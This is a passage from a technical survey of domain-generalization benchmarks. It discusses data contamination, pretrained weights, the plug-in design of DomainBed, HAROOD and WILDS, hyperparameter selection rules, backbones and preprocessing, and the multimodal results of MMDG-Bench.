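| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. This proves the leak, but the second column is not an estimate of ERNIE's ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. On GSM8K its score dropped from 91.21 to 17.21, and the remaining 17.21 points come from the 19.9% of problems that it did not recite. It therefore solved about 86% of those problems, compared with about 92% of the ones it did recite. The true effect of the leak could be as small as the difference between these two rates, or much larger if ERNIE had also trained on the problems it didn't recite.

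Statistical tests for contamination can't yet settle such cases. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three leading detectors on 25 language models, and the detectors were right in 201 of 335 evaluations. One detector compares a model's behavior on the suspect data with its behavior on reference data that the model has certainly not seen. It works if both sets come from the same distribution, but it wrongly flagged training data from two benchmarks that the OLMo 2 models had never trained on, possibly because the benchmarks' training and test parts differ in style or difficulty. This problem would be worse on an out-of-distribution benchmark, whose domains differ by design. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot replace disclosure of the training data.

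### Is a ban on pretraining realistic?

Practitioners use pretrained models, so a benchmark that forbids them tests models few people will deploy. Teterwak and colleagues defend their use of CLIP for this reason, calling it a more realistic setting than the one Yu and colleagues recommend. Yu and colleagues partly agree, saying that anyone who only wants the best target accuracy should use the strongest weights available, and that training from scratch could leave a large gap between evaluation and deployment.

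When the goal is to predict accuracy, the objection is right about familiar domains. A company that will sort drawings with a CLIP model should expect something like the 39.58% from the random web sample, because the model it deploys will have seen drawings too. The 17.81% would be too pessimistic. But accuracy that comes from remembering leaked test examples will not carry over to the company's future customers, because their images won't be in anybody's training data.

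A test domain that is familiar from pretraining becomes a problem when the deployment domain is less familiar. Public benchmarks and pretraining data both come from the web, but a clinic's recordings from its own sensor do not. A model may therefore score higher on a well-known public dataset than on the clinic's recordings, even if it has never seen any of the test examples.

The choice of pretrained weights for ranking methods depends on what the ranking is for. A company committed to ResNet-50 with labelled ImageNet weights should prefer the ranking made with those weights, in which Fishr beats RSC, though the order may change with other weights. A researcher who wants to know which method learns most from the source domains needs weights whose pretraining hasn't already taught the model what the benchmark tests.

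| Protocol | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Strongest pretrained weights, whole target | How accurate will a product be where pretraining covers its users' data? |
| Same weights, poorly aligned images only | How does it do on the cases that its weights handle badly? |
| Self-supervised weights | Which method learns most from the sources, if nobody gives it category names in advance? |
| Training from scratch, or on filtered data | Can a model reach a domain that was in none of its training data? |
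| Private data recorded after the model's release | Does a closed model work on examples it cannot have seen? |

A benchmark can answer more than one of these questions without much extra work. The easiest addition is to score the pretrained model with only its last layer trained, alongside every full method. If this had been standard on OfficeHome, readers would have seen at once that ERM's 65.5% was lower than the score from training only the last layer.

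Activity recognition can still set rules for pretrained models before it becomes common to use weights without checking what data they were trained on. BenchHAR has a good rule, which keeps its test datasets out of both pretraining and training. To follow this rule, anyone who submits a network pretrained elsewhere would have to list the datasets it was pretrained on. If the list includes PAMAP2, holding out two of that dataset's nine people doesn't test the network on unseen data, so the whole dataset has to be excluded as a target for that network.

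## Extensible design: how datasets, methods and networks plug in

New datasets, networks and training methods keep appearing after a benchmark's release. If outsiders can't add them, researchers test them elsewhere, with their own splits and settings, and the benchmark's rankings cover methods that few people still use.

DomainBed shows how much an open design can accommodate. The July 2020 preprint had nine methods, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's published version had fourteen. An October 2024 copy of the project's README, Ecosyste.ms' *Welcome to DomainBed*, has 32 method entries and 11 datasets, up from seven. Eleven of the method entries credit a contributor by account name, and several of these names match the methods' inventors.

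The README still links to results from October 2020, so anyone comparing a 2024 method with its rivals has to rerun the other methods. The implementations also use only two sizes of one image network, ResNet, although many newer methods start from CLIP.

### What a method must supply

Outsiders can add a dataset, method or network without rewriting the rest of the benchmark if it has an interface contract, which lists the functions each part must provide and the form of the data they exchange. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz require each DomainBed method to provide two functions. `update(minibatches)` performs one training step on a list of small labeled batches, one per source domain, and `predict(x)` returns predictions for a batch of inputs. A method that builds on the ERM code inherits its network, optimizer and `predict`, so its author only has to write a new `update`.

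Their example is GroupDRO, which takes about twenty lines. It needs a separate batch for each domain because it computes a loss ℓ for each source domain m and uses it to change that domain's weight q:

$$q_m \leftarrow \frac{q_m\,e^{\eta\,\ell_m}}{\sum_k q_k\,e^{\eta\,\ell_k}}$$

The network then trains on the weighted losses. The setting η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose three source domains start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The domain with the largest loss reaches a weight of 99.7% after 1,000 updates if η is 0.01, and after one update if η is 10.

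The contributor must also declare such settings in a registry, a file that gives each one a default and a range for random search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's own paper shows why this file is needed. Its table of settings gives GroupDRO's η a range of 0.1 to 10, which excludes the default of 0.01, but its sample code gives a range of 0.001 to 0.1. Searches over these two ranges would test very different versions of GroupDRO. Because the search reads its ranges from the registry, anyone can check there which one it used.

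The contract also enforces the domain generalization rule that methods can't train on target data, because `update` receives none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that giving `update` one more argument, for unlabeled target examples, would turn DomainBed into a testbed for domain adaptation. But `predict` receives a whole batch of test inputs, so a method could adjust itself to the batch's averages, which is test-time adaptation, and still satisfy the contract. Preventing this takes a written rule. For example, the *Submission guidelines* of MillionTrees, a benchmark for finding trees in aerial images, let a standard entry use batch statistics during training but require it to fix them for evaluation.

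### HAROOD's configuration file and WILDS's metadata

In HAROOD, a contributor writes each method in its own file, with the same functions as the others, then registers it and adds an entry describing it. Experiments start from a configuration file. Lu and colleagues' eight-line example sets the method (ERM), the dataset (DSADS), the task (new person), the domain to hold out (number 0), the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of passes over the data and an output folder. Users can override any of these settings for a single run, but a run with a hand-picked learning rate no longer follows the benchmark's search, so a published score should come with its full configuration.

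The task name needs a definition too. Lu and colleagues list a fifth scenario, "cross-device", on the dataset's web page, and their paper's appendix reports such a test on DSADS. The 16 methods scored between 5.8% and 8.0%, barely above the 5.3% expected from guessing. All DSADS recordings come from the same model of sensor unit, so the domains can't be different products. They may be the unit's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, which measure different physical quantities. If so, the low scores are unsurprising and don't show how well a model would work on another brand of watch. Requiring builders to list what each domain contains would prevent this confusion.

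According to WILDS's *Get started*, the installed package downloads the data, supplies fixed splits and computes the official scores, but it does not train models. The training scripts are separate examples. Researchers can train a model however they like, save its predictions and score the file.

| | DomainBed | HAROOD | WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a method | `update`, `predict` and a registry entry | One file, registration and a metadata entry | A file of predictions, or a new example script |
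| Adding a dataset | Image folders and a short class | A code contribution | An email to the team |
| Recording domains | One folder per domain | Numbered domains for each task | Several labels per example |
| Training | Run by the benchmark's code | Run by the benchmark's code | Left to the researcher |

WILDS is less open to new datasets, since its team asks would-be contributors to get in touch. As of April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, the code had not changed since January 2024. The lack of updates matters less for new methods than it would in DomainBed, because WILDS can score predictions from a new kind of network without changes to the package.

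WILDS also attaches metadata to every example, such as the camera or hospital it came from, and its Grouper tool forms domains from whichever labels the user chooses. DomainBed's folders give each image only one domain label. That would not be enough for the DSADS split that holds out two people and one sensor position together, because each window needs a label for the person and another for the position. A separate folder for each combination wouldn't help by itself, because leaving out the folder for person 7's right leg would keep data from person 7's left arm in the training set.

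Default settings also affect comparisons between methods. By default, WILDS's group loader, which builds batches from chosen domains, picks domains with equal probability, so small domains get extra weight. A method that uses this loader therefore differs from ERM in its sampling as well as its loss. Running ERM with the same loader would separate the two effects.

### Adding a wrist-sensor dataset

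DomainBed's and HAROOD's developers both write, correctly, that adding a dataset takes a few lines of code, but the contributor has to make many decisions before writing them.

Suppose a lab has recorded 24 people for 40 minutes each with an accelerometer and a gyroscope on the wrist, at 64 readings per second. It wants to use the data in a new-person test and, alongside DSADS, USC-HAD, UCI-HAR and PAMAP2, in a new-dataset test. None of those four uses 64 readings per second. The lab's declaration might look like this:

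```
dataset WristDay
  signals:    accelerometer x, y, z (g)
              gyroscope x, y, z (degrees per second)
  rate:       recorded at 64 per second
              filter out motion above 12.5 cycles per second
              resample to 25 per second
  window:     2 seconds (50 readings), no overlap
  scaling:    computed from source domains only
  labels:     walk -> walking
              sit -> sitting
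              stand -> standing
              lie -> lying
              stairs -> DROP (direction unknown)
  metadata:   person, wrist (left or right), session, device
  domains:    A = people 1-6     B = people 7-12
              C = people 13-18   D = people 19-24
  validation: people 1, 7, 13, 19, when their group is a source
  score:      macro F1 for each target group, then the mean
              (also report accuracy)
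```

The lab chooses a sampling rate of 25 readings per second because DSADS, the slowest of the four datasets, uses that rate. Data sampled at this rate can't represent motion faster than 12.5 cycles per second. Without the filter, a vibration at 20 cycles per second would look like one at 5, which is close to the rhythm of human movement. The other datasets need the same rate and window length, or walking will again appear faster in some than in others.

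Contributors can't leave the window length to each method's author, because it can change which method scores higher. In HAROOD's time test on EMG gestures, VREx, a method that evens out the losses across domains, scored 62.7% with windows of 100 readings and 76.1% with windows of 500, while ERM scored 75.4% and 75.6%.

UCI-HAR has only six activities, so the six that HAROOD's four datasets share must be walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying. The lab recorded "stairs" without a direction. Guessing the direction would add wrong labels, and merging the two stair activities in every dataset would change the task, so existing scores would no longer be comparable. Dropping the stairs windows avoids both problems but leaves two of the six activities with no test examples in this dataset. The new-person test can keep "stairs" as its own class, so the two tests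 need separate label maps.

Each person supplies 1,200 windows before any are dropped, so each group of six people has 7,200. When group D is the target domain, the three source groups contain 21,600 windows. Holding back one person from each source group leaves 18,000 windows for training and 3,600 for choosing settings, with no person in both sets.

The lab reports macro F1, which weights activities equally, because people sit far more than they walk. It also reports accuracy so that its results can be compared with HAROOD's.

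To test CORAL on group D, the configuration file then needs only a few lines:

```
algorithm:  CORAL
task:       cross_people
dataset:    wristday
test_envs:  [3]
```

None of the lab's decisions about filtering, labels or validation appear in this file. Two labs could run identical configuration files on different versions of the dataset and get different scores, so the declaration needs to include the dataset's version number, and the benchmark needs to print that number with every result.

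### Methods that fit the contract badly

Some methods slot in easily. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Sensor-Based Activity Recognition via Categorical Concept Invariant Learning*, introduced CCIL, which adds one term to ERM's loss. For each window i, the method multiplies every feature by the final layer's weight for every activity, which gives a matrix M of contributions. It then penalizes the distance between that matrix and a running average for windows with the same label:

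$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ERM}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert M_i-\hat{M}_{y_i}\big\rVert^2$$

Here N is the number of windows in the batch, y is the window's label and α sets the strength of the penalty. A contributor could write this inside `update` if the contract lets a method read the final layer's weights and store the running averages between steps. HAROOD's 16 methods don't include CCIL, so adding it would be a good test of how easily others can extend the benchmark.

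LAG fits less well because it aligns both local and global features across domains, and Lu and colleagues had to add a branch to capture the global ones. They kept the rest of the backbone the same for every method. LAG also has an additional bottleneck layer, which they did not specifically optimize, to keep the comparison fair. They found that optimizing it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Comparing LAG with an ERM model that has the same branch would show how much of any gain comes from the larger network.

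When Lu and colleagues tried five more networks on the EMG data, they reported results for 15 methods and left out LAG. They give no reason, but a method with its own branch probably needs extra work for every new network. The experiment also shows that a network can plug in and still perform poorly. ERM scored 70.2% with a mid-sized network, but no method scored above 29.4% with either of the two recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step, and several scored close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. Scores that low suggest that training failed, perhaps because of the learning rates, so they are weak evidence that recurrent networks suit the task badly.

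DDLearn does a lot of preprocessing before the first training step, and Lu and colleagues' chart of running times leaves this out. They say in the text that DDLearn takes the longest overall, but a reader who looks only at the chart would underestimate its running time. A contract with a third function, such as `prepare(sources)`, would let the benchmark time this work and ensure that it uses only source data. The extra time affects training rather than inference, since all 16 methods took between 29 and 32 seconds for 100 inference runs.

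### A language model among trained networks

A prompted language model has no training step, so it can't implement an `update` function. Lu and colleagues added a separate interface for such models. They used it to test HARGPT, the prompting approach of Ji and colleagues, with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. On two of the four groups of people in USC-HAD, it scored 5.48% and 5.54%, while a small network with ordinary training scored 67.08% and 64.79%.

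The comparison between the two kinds of model is not like-for-like, because the network was trained on labeled windows from ten other people and HARGPT used none. USC-HAD's 12 activities also include pairs, such as turning left and turning right, that are hard to tell apart from raw numbers without knowing which way the sensor was facing.

The language model's score is below the 8.3% expected from random guessing. The model may have given the same rare activity for most windows, or many of its answers may not have matched any valid label. Lu and colleagues do not describe the prompt or say how they scored invalid answers, so the low score could be due to a formatting fault as much as a lack of ability.

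The trained network's scores are also hard to reconcile with those of Xiong and colleagues, who report ERM scores of 81.0%, 57.7%, 74.0% and 65.9% on what should be the same four groups. HAROOD's ERM averages 71.75% over its four groups. If the scores of 67.08% and 64.79% for groups 0 and 2 belong to that average, groups 1 and 3 must average 77.6%, though Xiong and colleagues scored lowest on those two. Either the groups differ or Lu and colleagues used a separate run for the language-model comparison. This could change the gap in that comparison by about ten points, but would not close it.

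The comparison does show that a company with plenty of labeled data should not replace its small network with this model and prompt. To learn what language models can do on this task, researchers would need to give a current model some labeled source examples, describe how the sensor was worn and count invalid answers separately. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-OSS 120B, and some can now write and run code, so one of them could train a small classifier on the source data. Such a system doesn't fit DomainBed's contract, but a benchmark that scores prediction files could include it.

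When a benchmark accepts prediction files, its organizers can't see how an entrant produced them. The MillionTrees organizers ask for results on at least three random seeds and forbid any use of the test set for training or model selection. They also have a separate class for entries that use outside unlabeled data or specialize in particular datasets. HAROOD could put language models in a separate class too, so that readers would not mistake a difference in training data for a difference in method.

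### When a new version scores below the original

Even a method that fits the benchmark's interface may perform worse when another team reimplements it. With a convolutional network (CNN) and training-domain validation, LAG ranked 12th of 16 in HAROOD and DDLearn 15th. With a Transformer, LAG rose to third and DDLearn stayed 15th. Lu and colleagues write that these results "fall short of the dominance reported in their original papers", and suggest that the changes they made for consistency may be the cause. The original gains may also have depended on how the inventors tested the methods.

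The results for LAG give some support to the second explanation. Lu and colleagues describe its original tests as new-person tests on datasets such as DSADS and USC-HAD. HAROOD's version of LAG still beats ordinary training (ERM) by 3.9 points on DSADS and 3.5 on USC-HAD, but six other methods beat LAG on DSADS and two beat it on USC-HAD. LAG has therefore lost its original lead over rival methods, as one would expect if they had been tuned less carefully in the original comparison.

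Other results suggest a fault in the new versions. With a Transformer, DDLearn scored 10.9% on new people in DSADS, where the other 15 methods scored between 81% and 89%. Choosing its settings by target accuracy raised its score only to 11.0%. The same combination scored 77.7% on PAMAP2, ahead of ERM, so something specific to DSADS probably breaks the code.

LAG's worst result, in the position test with a CNN, also looks suspicious. It scored 18.6%, against 30.6% for ERM. CORAL, MMD, GroupDRO and Fish scored between 18.7% and 19.5%, while nine methods scored between 29.5% and 30.6%. The five low scorers work in quite different ways. GroupDRO, for instance, only reweights ERM's losses. The gap disappeared with a Transformer, where all 16 methods scored between 40% and 46%. A difference in setup, such as convolutional filter size, could explain the two clusters better than the methods do, but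 the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

HAROOD's limit of 20 combinations per method also put the two specialized methods at a greater disadvantage. It covers all 20 combinations that Lu and colleagues list for ERM, but only a fifth of the 100 for LAG and a twentieth of the 400 for DDLearn. DDLearn is also designed for small training sets, whereas HAROOD trains it on all the available source-domain data. It could work well on small datasets and still deserve a low rank here.

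Lu and colleagues invite inventors to contribute their own implementations. This would add little expertise for LAG and DDLearn, because Wang Lu and Jindong Wang, two of HAROOD's three authors, also co-wrote the papers on those methods. Unfamiliarity with the two methods or bias against them is therefore unlikely to explain their results. For other methods, an inventor's code is better evidence that the benchmark tests the method faithfully, as long as the inventor gets no larger tuning budget than anyone else.

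Other entries besides LAG and DDLearn may also differ from the published methods. ERM++, which ranked first with a CNN, contains only some of the improvements its inventors proposed. MLDG, a method that rehearses domain shifts during training, averaged 35% with a CNN, and on one EMG task it put nearly every window in a single class. In DomainBed's results on PACS, however, MLDG averaged within one point of ERM.

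The most useful way to distinguish between the explanations would be to run each method twice more, once using HAROOD's version under the original test conditions and once using the method's original code under HAROOD's conditions.

| HAROOD's version, original conditions | Inventors' code, HAROOD's conditions | Likely cause of the lost gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain returns | No gain | The test conditions |
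| No gain | Gain remains | The rewritten code |
| No gain | No gain | Both |
| Gain returns | Gain remains | A change in the code that matters only under HAROOD's conditions |

Before accepting a new version of a published method, a benchmark could require the contributor to run it under the original conditions. The contributor would have to reproduce the published score to within the variation between random seeds, or state the difference next to the method's name. DomainBed's developers describe their automated tests as a sanity check, which can catch code that crashes. DDLearn's Transformer version ran without crashing but scored 10.9%, so only a test with an expected score would have caught the problem.

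## One evaluation pipeline for every method: model selection, backbone, preprocessing and score

Two teams can run the same code for a method on the same data and still publish different scores if one of them chose the learning rate by looking at the test results. A fair benchmark therefore has to standardize the method's code and also how teams choose settings, choose a network, prepare the data and turn predictions into a ranking.

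### Why a method needs a selection rule

In a 2020 review, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some domain generalization papers chose settings by untested rules of thumb, and others didn't say how they chose them. Readers couldn't rule out that the researchers had used the test data to choose settings, and a difference in tuning could look like a difference between methods.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model. Any rule for choosing them relies on an assumption about how the target relates to the sources, and finding reasonable assumptions is central to domain generalization research. The two authors conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. CORAL, for example, adds a penalty to ERM's loss and is identical to ERM when the penalty's strength is zero, so a full description of CORAL has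 to include how to choose that strength.

DomainBed implements three rules.

| Rule | How researchers pick a setting | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Take the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from all the sources | The target resembles the sources |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Train once without each source in turn, average the accuracies on the omitted sources, then retrain the best setting on all of them | Sources and target are like random draws from one family of domains |
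| Oracle selection | Take the model with the highest accuracy on a held-back part of the target | Someone has labeled target data |

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is the closest of the source-only rules to actual use for a recognizer that will be used on new wearers, because it scores each setting on people the model has not trained on. But it requires more training. With four domains, each setting needs four networks for the final tests and six more for the cross-validation, one for every pair of omitted domains. Lu and colleagues left this rule out of HAROOD and used the other two.

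Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green digits, shows how source-only selection rules can fail. A quarter of its labels are flipped at random, so a model that uses the digit's shape is 75% accurate in every domain. A model that uses color is 90% accurate in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. If the third domain is the target, source-only rules would select the color model because it is more accurate in both source domains.

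| Model goes by | Average on the two sources | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% |

When the reversed domain is the target, training-domain validation and leave-one-domain-out cross-validation both pick the color model, because color works in both source domains. Only target data reveals the mistake. When either of the other domains is the target, the reversed domain is among the sources and ordinary training can learn shape. Accuracies of 75% on those two targets and 10% on the reversed one average 53%, close to the 51.5% to 52.0% that all nine of DomainBed's methods scored under training-domain validation.

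### A method that brings its own rule

A benchmark can let each method bring its own model selection rule and still have one evaluation pipeline if it gives every method the same source data and the same number of trials. Each method's inventor then decides how to use them.

In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) propose a method of this kind. They first train a network to extract features that, together with the true label, predict an image's source domain. In Colored MNIST these features should capture color, because the domains differ in how color relates to the label. They then pair each validation image with one that has similar features but a different label, such as a red digit labeled 1 with a red digit labeled 0. On the paired images, color predicts the label correctly only half the time, so relying on it no longer improves the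 validation score.

They scored 71.2% on Colored MNIST without using target data, including 69.7% on the reversed domain. They also paired the training images, so the result doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed. The method assumes that the features separating the source domains are irrelevant to the label. That holds for Colored MNIST by construction, but it may not hold for activity recognition. If one group of wearers is older than another, the groups may differ in gait, which the recognizer needs.

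### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods on seven image datasets, with 20 random settings for each method and target. They repeated the whole study twice more with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. Researchers more often repeat only the final training with a few random seeds, which doesn't show whether a method won because its search happened to find a good setting.

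The table shows four of the nine methods. The first three columns are averages over all seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Colored MNIST, training-domain | Colored MNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
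| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

Under training-domain validation the best method, CORAL, beat ERM by 0.2 points. No method's average was more than a point above ERM's under any of the three rules. The lack of larger gains may be due as much to the datasets as to the methods, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of accuracy on the line.

IRM, which looks for features that allow one classifier to be optimal in every domain, ranked eighth of nine under training-domain validation and second under oracle selection. Colored MNIST accounts for the whole rise. On the other six datasets, IRM's average was 1.1 points below ERM's under training-domain validation and 1.8 points below under oracle selection. Comparing IRM chosen by oracle selection with ERM chosen by training-domain validation would therefore show an 18-point lead for IRM on Colored MNIST. When both methods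 used the same selection rule, IRM led by 12 points under oracle selection and had no lead under training-domain validation.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did worst, though most of ERM's 3.2-point loss also comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM fell to 34.2%. Colored MNIST has three domains, so holding out the target and one source leaves only one to train on. The model learns that domain's color rule, which usually fails on the held-out source, so cross-validation can select a setting with which the model learns nothing and scores 50%. Methods that compare training domains also have only one to work with. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against using leave-one-domain-out on datasets with many domains, such as BenchHAR's 14 collections.

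The ERM baseline also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They say this doesn't refute the earlier work, since the rival methods might improve with the same changes.

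DomainBed's scores changed after the first version. Yu and colleagues reproduce later scores from its code repository for four of the seven datasets. On those four, ERM's average went from 68.0% to 67.6% and CORAL's from 68.5% to 68.8%, which widened CORAL's lead from 0.6 to 1.2 points. MMD's score on DomainNet fell from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, probably because of the training failures mentioned earlier. ERM is still hard to beat, but whether any method beats it by more than a point depends on the version and on which datasets go into the average.

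### Choosing settings on target data

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moment Alignment* that target-domain selection is the more realistic rule, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little target data. They add that, when the distribution shifts, a model chosen on source-like data shouldn't be expected to be the best one for the target. They report their main DomainBed results under target-domain selection and put the results under training-domain selection in an appendix.

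Their method, CMA, averaged 71.5% on five datasets, and ERM averaged 69.2%. Most of that 2.3-point lead again comes from Colored MNIST, where CMA beat ERM by 8 points. Without that dataset, the lead is 1.0 point.

Checking a finished model on target data can stop a bad launch, but it doesn't make the model better. Choosing among 20 models with target data is different, because someone with enough labeled data to do that could also train on it, and the problem would then no longer be domain generalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make this point about cartoons, saying that anyone who wanted to classify them would find it easiest to label a small set.

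The amount of target data also matters. DomainBed's oracle uses a fifth of the target, which for an average domain is about 500 labeled images in PACS and almost 20,000 in DomainNet. Most practitioners wouldn't consider 20,000 labels a small sample. With 50 labeled windows, the measured accuracy of a recognizer that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about 6 points, so a company couldn't reliably tell which of two similar settings is better. But it could easily tell a model with 10% accuracy from one with 75%, as on Colored MNIST. A small target sample is most useful where source-only selection fails badly. A benchmark could model this case by giving every method the same 50 target labels and adding a baseline that trains on them.

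Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle selection only as a diagnostic for methods that have no selection rule yet. They require researchers to label such results as oracle results and to limit access to the target domain. In DomainBed, researchers can check a method's target accuracy 20 times, once per hyperparameter setting and only at the end of training, so they cannot stop training when that accuracy peaks.

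Yu and colleagues measured how much oracle selection raises target accuracy and examined how to reduce this gain. They trained on three domains of a dataset, tested on the other three, and compared the target accuracy of the setting chosen on source data with the best target accuracy of any setting. With three target domains, oracle selection has to choose one setting for all of them, instead of the best setting for each.

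| Target domains | Gain, one target | Gain, two targets | Gain, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The gain in percentage points shrinks by between a third and four fifths. Testing on three targets doesn't help if the same unusual setting works best on all of them, and it leaves fewer domains for training. Even so, a gain of 1.26 points is larger than any DomainBed method's lead over ERM, so mixing the two selection rules in one table could decide which method comes first.

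Training-domain validation doesn't completely prevent leakage either. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can use target results to narrow the range of settings before the official search. Publishing the ranges before anyone runs a test would make this harder.

### Three meanings of "oracle"

The word "oracle" describes a different procedure in each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Trained on | What researchers do with the target |
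|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Sources | Choose among 20 models on a fifth of the target and report accuracy on the rest |
| HAROOD | Sources | Report the best score any setting reached on the target |
| MMDG-Bench | The target itself | Train on it, to get an upper reference |

Oracle selection raised ERM's average by 1.9 points in DomainBed and raised scores by nearly 2 points in HAROOD. In MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine inputs such as video and sound, the "Oracle" is 22 points above the best method on one dataset. That "Oracle" is not the same thing as oracle selection, so the gap does not mean that better tuning could add 22 points.

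Lu and colleagues say they did not set aside part of the test set for model selection because doing so would compromise the test. But their selection procedure uses more target information than DomainBed's, since it selects and scores models on the same images or windows. They present the result as an estimate of the best each method could achieve, which is a fair use of it.

Part of HAROOD's 2-point gain may come from luck. If 20 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would on average be 1.9 points above the mean, and retraining with the winning setting would lose that gain. HAROOD's settings are surely not all equally good, since the learning rates for ERM alone range from 0.001 to 0.1. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, and retraining each winning setting with new seeds would show how much.

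The ranking of methods changed less than their scores. With a convolutional network (CNN), ERM++ came first under both selection rules, and ERM rose from 11th under training-domain validation to 8th under oracle selection. Lu and colleagues describe the overall order as largely consistent.

### One backbone or several

Switching networks affected HAROOD's ranking of methods more than changing the selection rule did. ERM++ ranked first with a CNN and 14th with a Transformer. ANDMask, which updates a weight only if the gradients from all source domains would move it in the same direction, ranked 14th with the CNN and in the top three with the Transformer. Testing with only one network would therefore have led to nearly opposite recommendations about these two methods, depending on the network.

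The size of the network also matters. The extra networks Lu and colleagues tried on EMG gestures included small, medium and large versions of one design. The table compares ERM with Fish, which encourages gradients from different domains to point the same way.

| Network | ERM | Fish | Fish's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.2% | 77.5% | 11.3 |
| Medium | 70.2% | 76.9% | 6.7 |
| Large | 71.7% | 76.0% | 4.3 |

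ERM gained from a larger network and Fish didn't. DomainBed's results fit this pattern, because its strong ERM baseline also used a larger network than earlier papers did. The comparison of ERM and Fish covers only one dataset, so the trend may not hold elsewhere. If it does, specialized methods are more useful on a watch with little memory than on a server, and a benchmark that tests only large networks will underestimate them for the watch.

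Using one backbone for every method is the simplest way to make the comparison equal, but the ranking then applies only to that backbone. Running two, as HAROOD does, shows whether the ranking holds for both. DomainBed's definition of model selection includes the choice of architecture, so each method could also divide its trials between a CNN and a Transformer and let the selection rule pick one. That would help a company choose a method and backbone to use, while separate rankings are better for finding out why a method works.

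### Preprocessing

A pipeline also has to prepare the data the same way for every method, but that preparation can favor some methods over others. Window length, for example, affects other methods besides VREx. The table shows ranks among the 16 methods on EMG gestures.

| Method | Rank, 100 readings | Rank, 200 readings | Rank, 500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fishr | 2 | 2 | 1 |
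| VREx | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| ERM | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Mixup | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Window length does not change the top two or bottom two places, but a researcher could present VREx as a strong method by choosing windows of 500 readings, without changing its code. Lu and colleagues make window length a single adjustable parameter, which is convenient for experiments, but an official ranking needs a fixed length or an average over several.

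Lu and colleagues write that ERM++ dominates HAROOD's later-time tests with a CNN, but in the table it ranks 11th on this later-time test at the standard window length of 200 readings. Either EMG is an exception among the three datasets or they ran the window-length experiment with different settings.

A benchmark also needs a rule for augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same random crops, flips and color changes on photographs, but none on Rotated MNIST, whose domains are digits turned by different angles. A method that rotated its training images there would be training on the same kind of change the test uses. The equivalent for a wearable would be to rotate the accelerometer's axes at random, which simulates a strap worn crookedly. This is sensible in a product, so a benchmark should either allow it for every method,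 including ERM, or list it as a separate method.

They also changed how Rotated MNIST's domains are built. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so the target contains digits that the model has already seen at another angle. They consider this a leak of test data, so they gave each domain different digits. HAROOD's sensor-position domains have the same kind of leak because they share people and moments.

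### Are the gains over ERM really marginal?

Dong and colleagues built MMDG-Bench in May 2026 to test whether progress in multimodal domain generalization is real. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets and 95 cross-domain tasks, training 7,402 networks in total. They conclude that specialized methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM when the evaluation is fair, but their tables support this only for some tasks.

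The table below covers the tests with several source domains. The MOOSA method adds two training tasks, predicting one kind of input from another and reassembling shuffled pieces.

| Test | ERM | MOOSA | Average of the eight methods | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults from vibration and sound | 69.90% | 78.23% | 73.16% | 99.87% |
| Kitchen actions from video and sound | 59.78% | 63.76% | 62.75% | 71.05% |
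| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.93% | 70.95% | 69.56% | 92.81% |
| Sentiment from video, sound and text | 65.63% | 66.60% | 64.31% | 75.22% |

MOOSA beat ERM by 8.3 points on motor faults, with leads of 6.8 to 9.1 points across the four operating conditions. On sentiment it led by 1.0 point, and four of the eight specialized methods did worse than ERM. The gain was "marginal" on sentiment but not on motor faults, where MOOSA closed more than a quarter of the gap to the model trained on the target.

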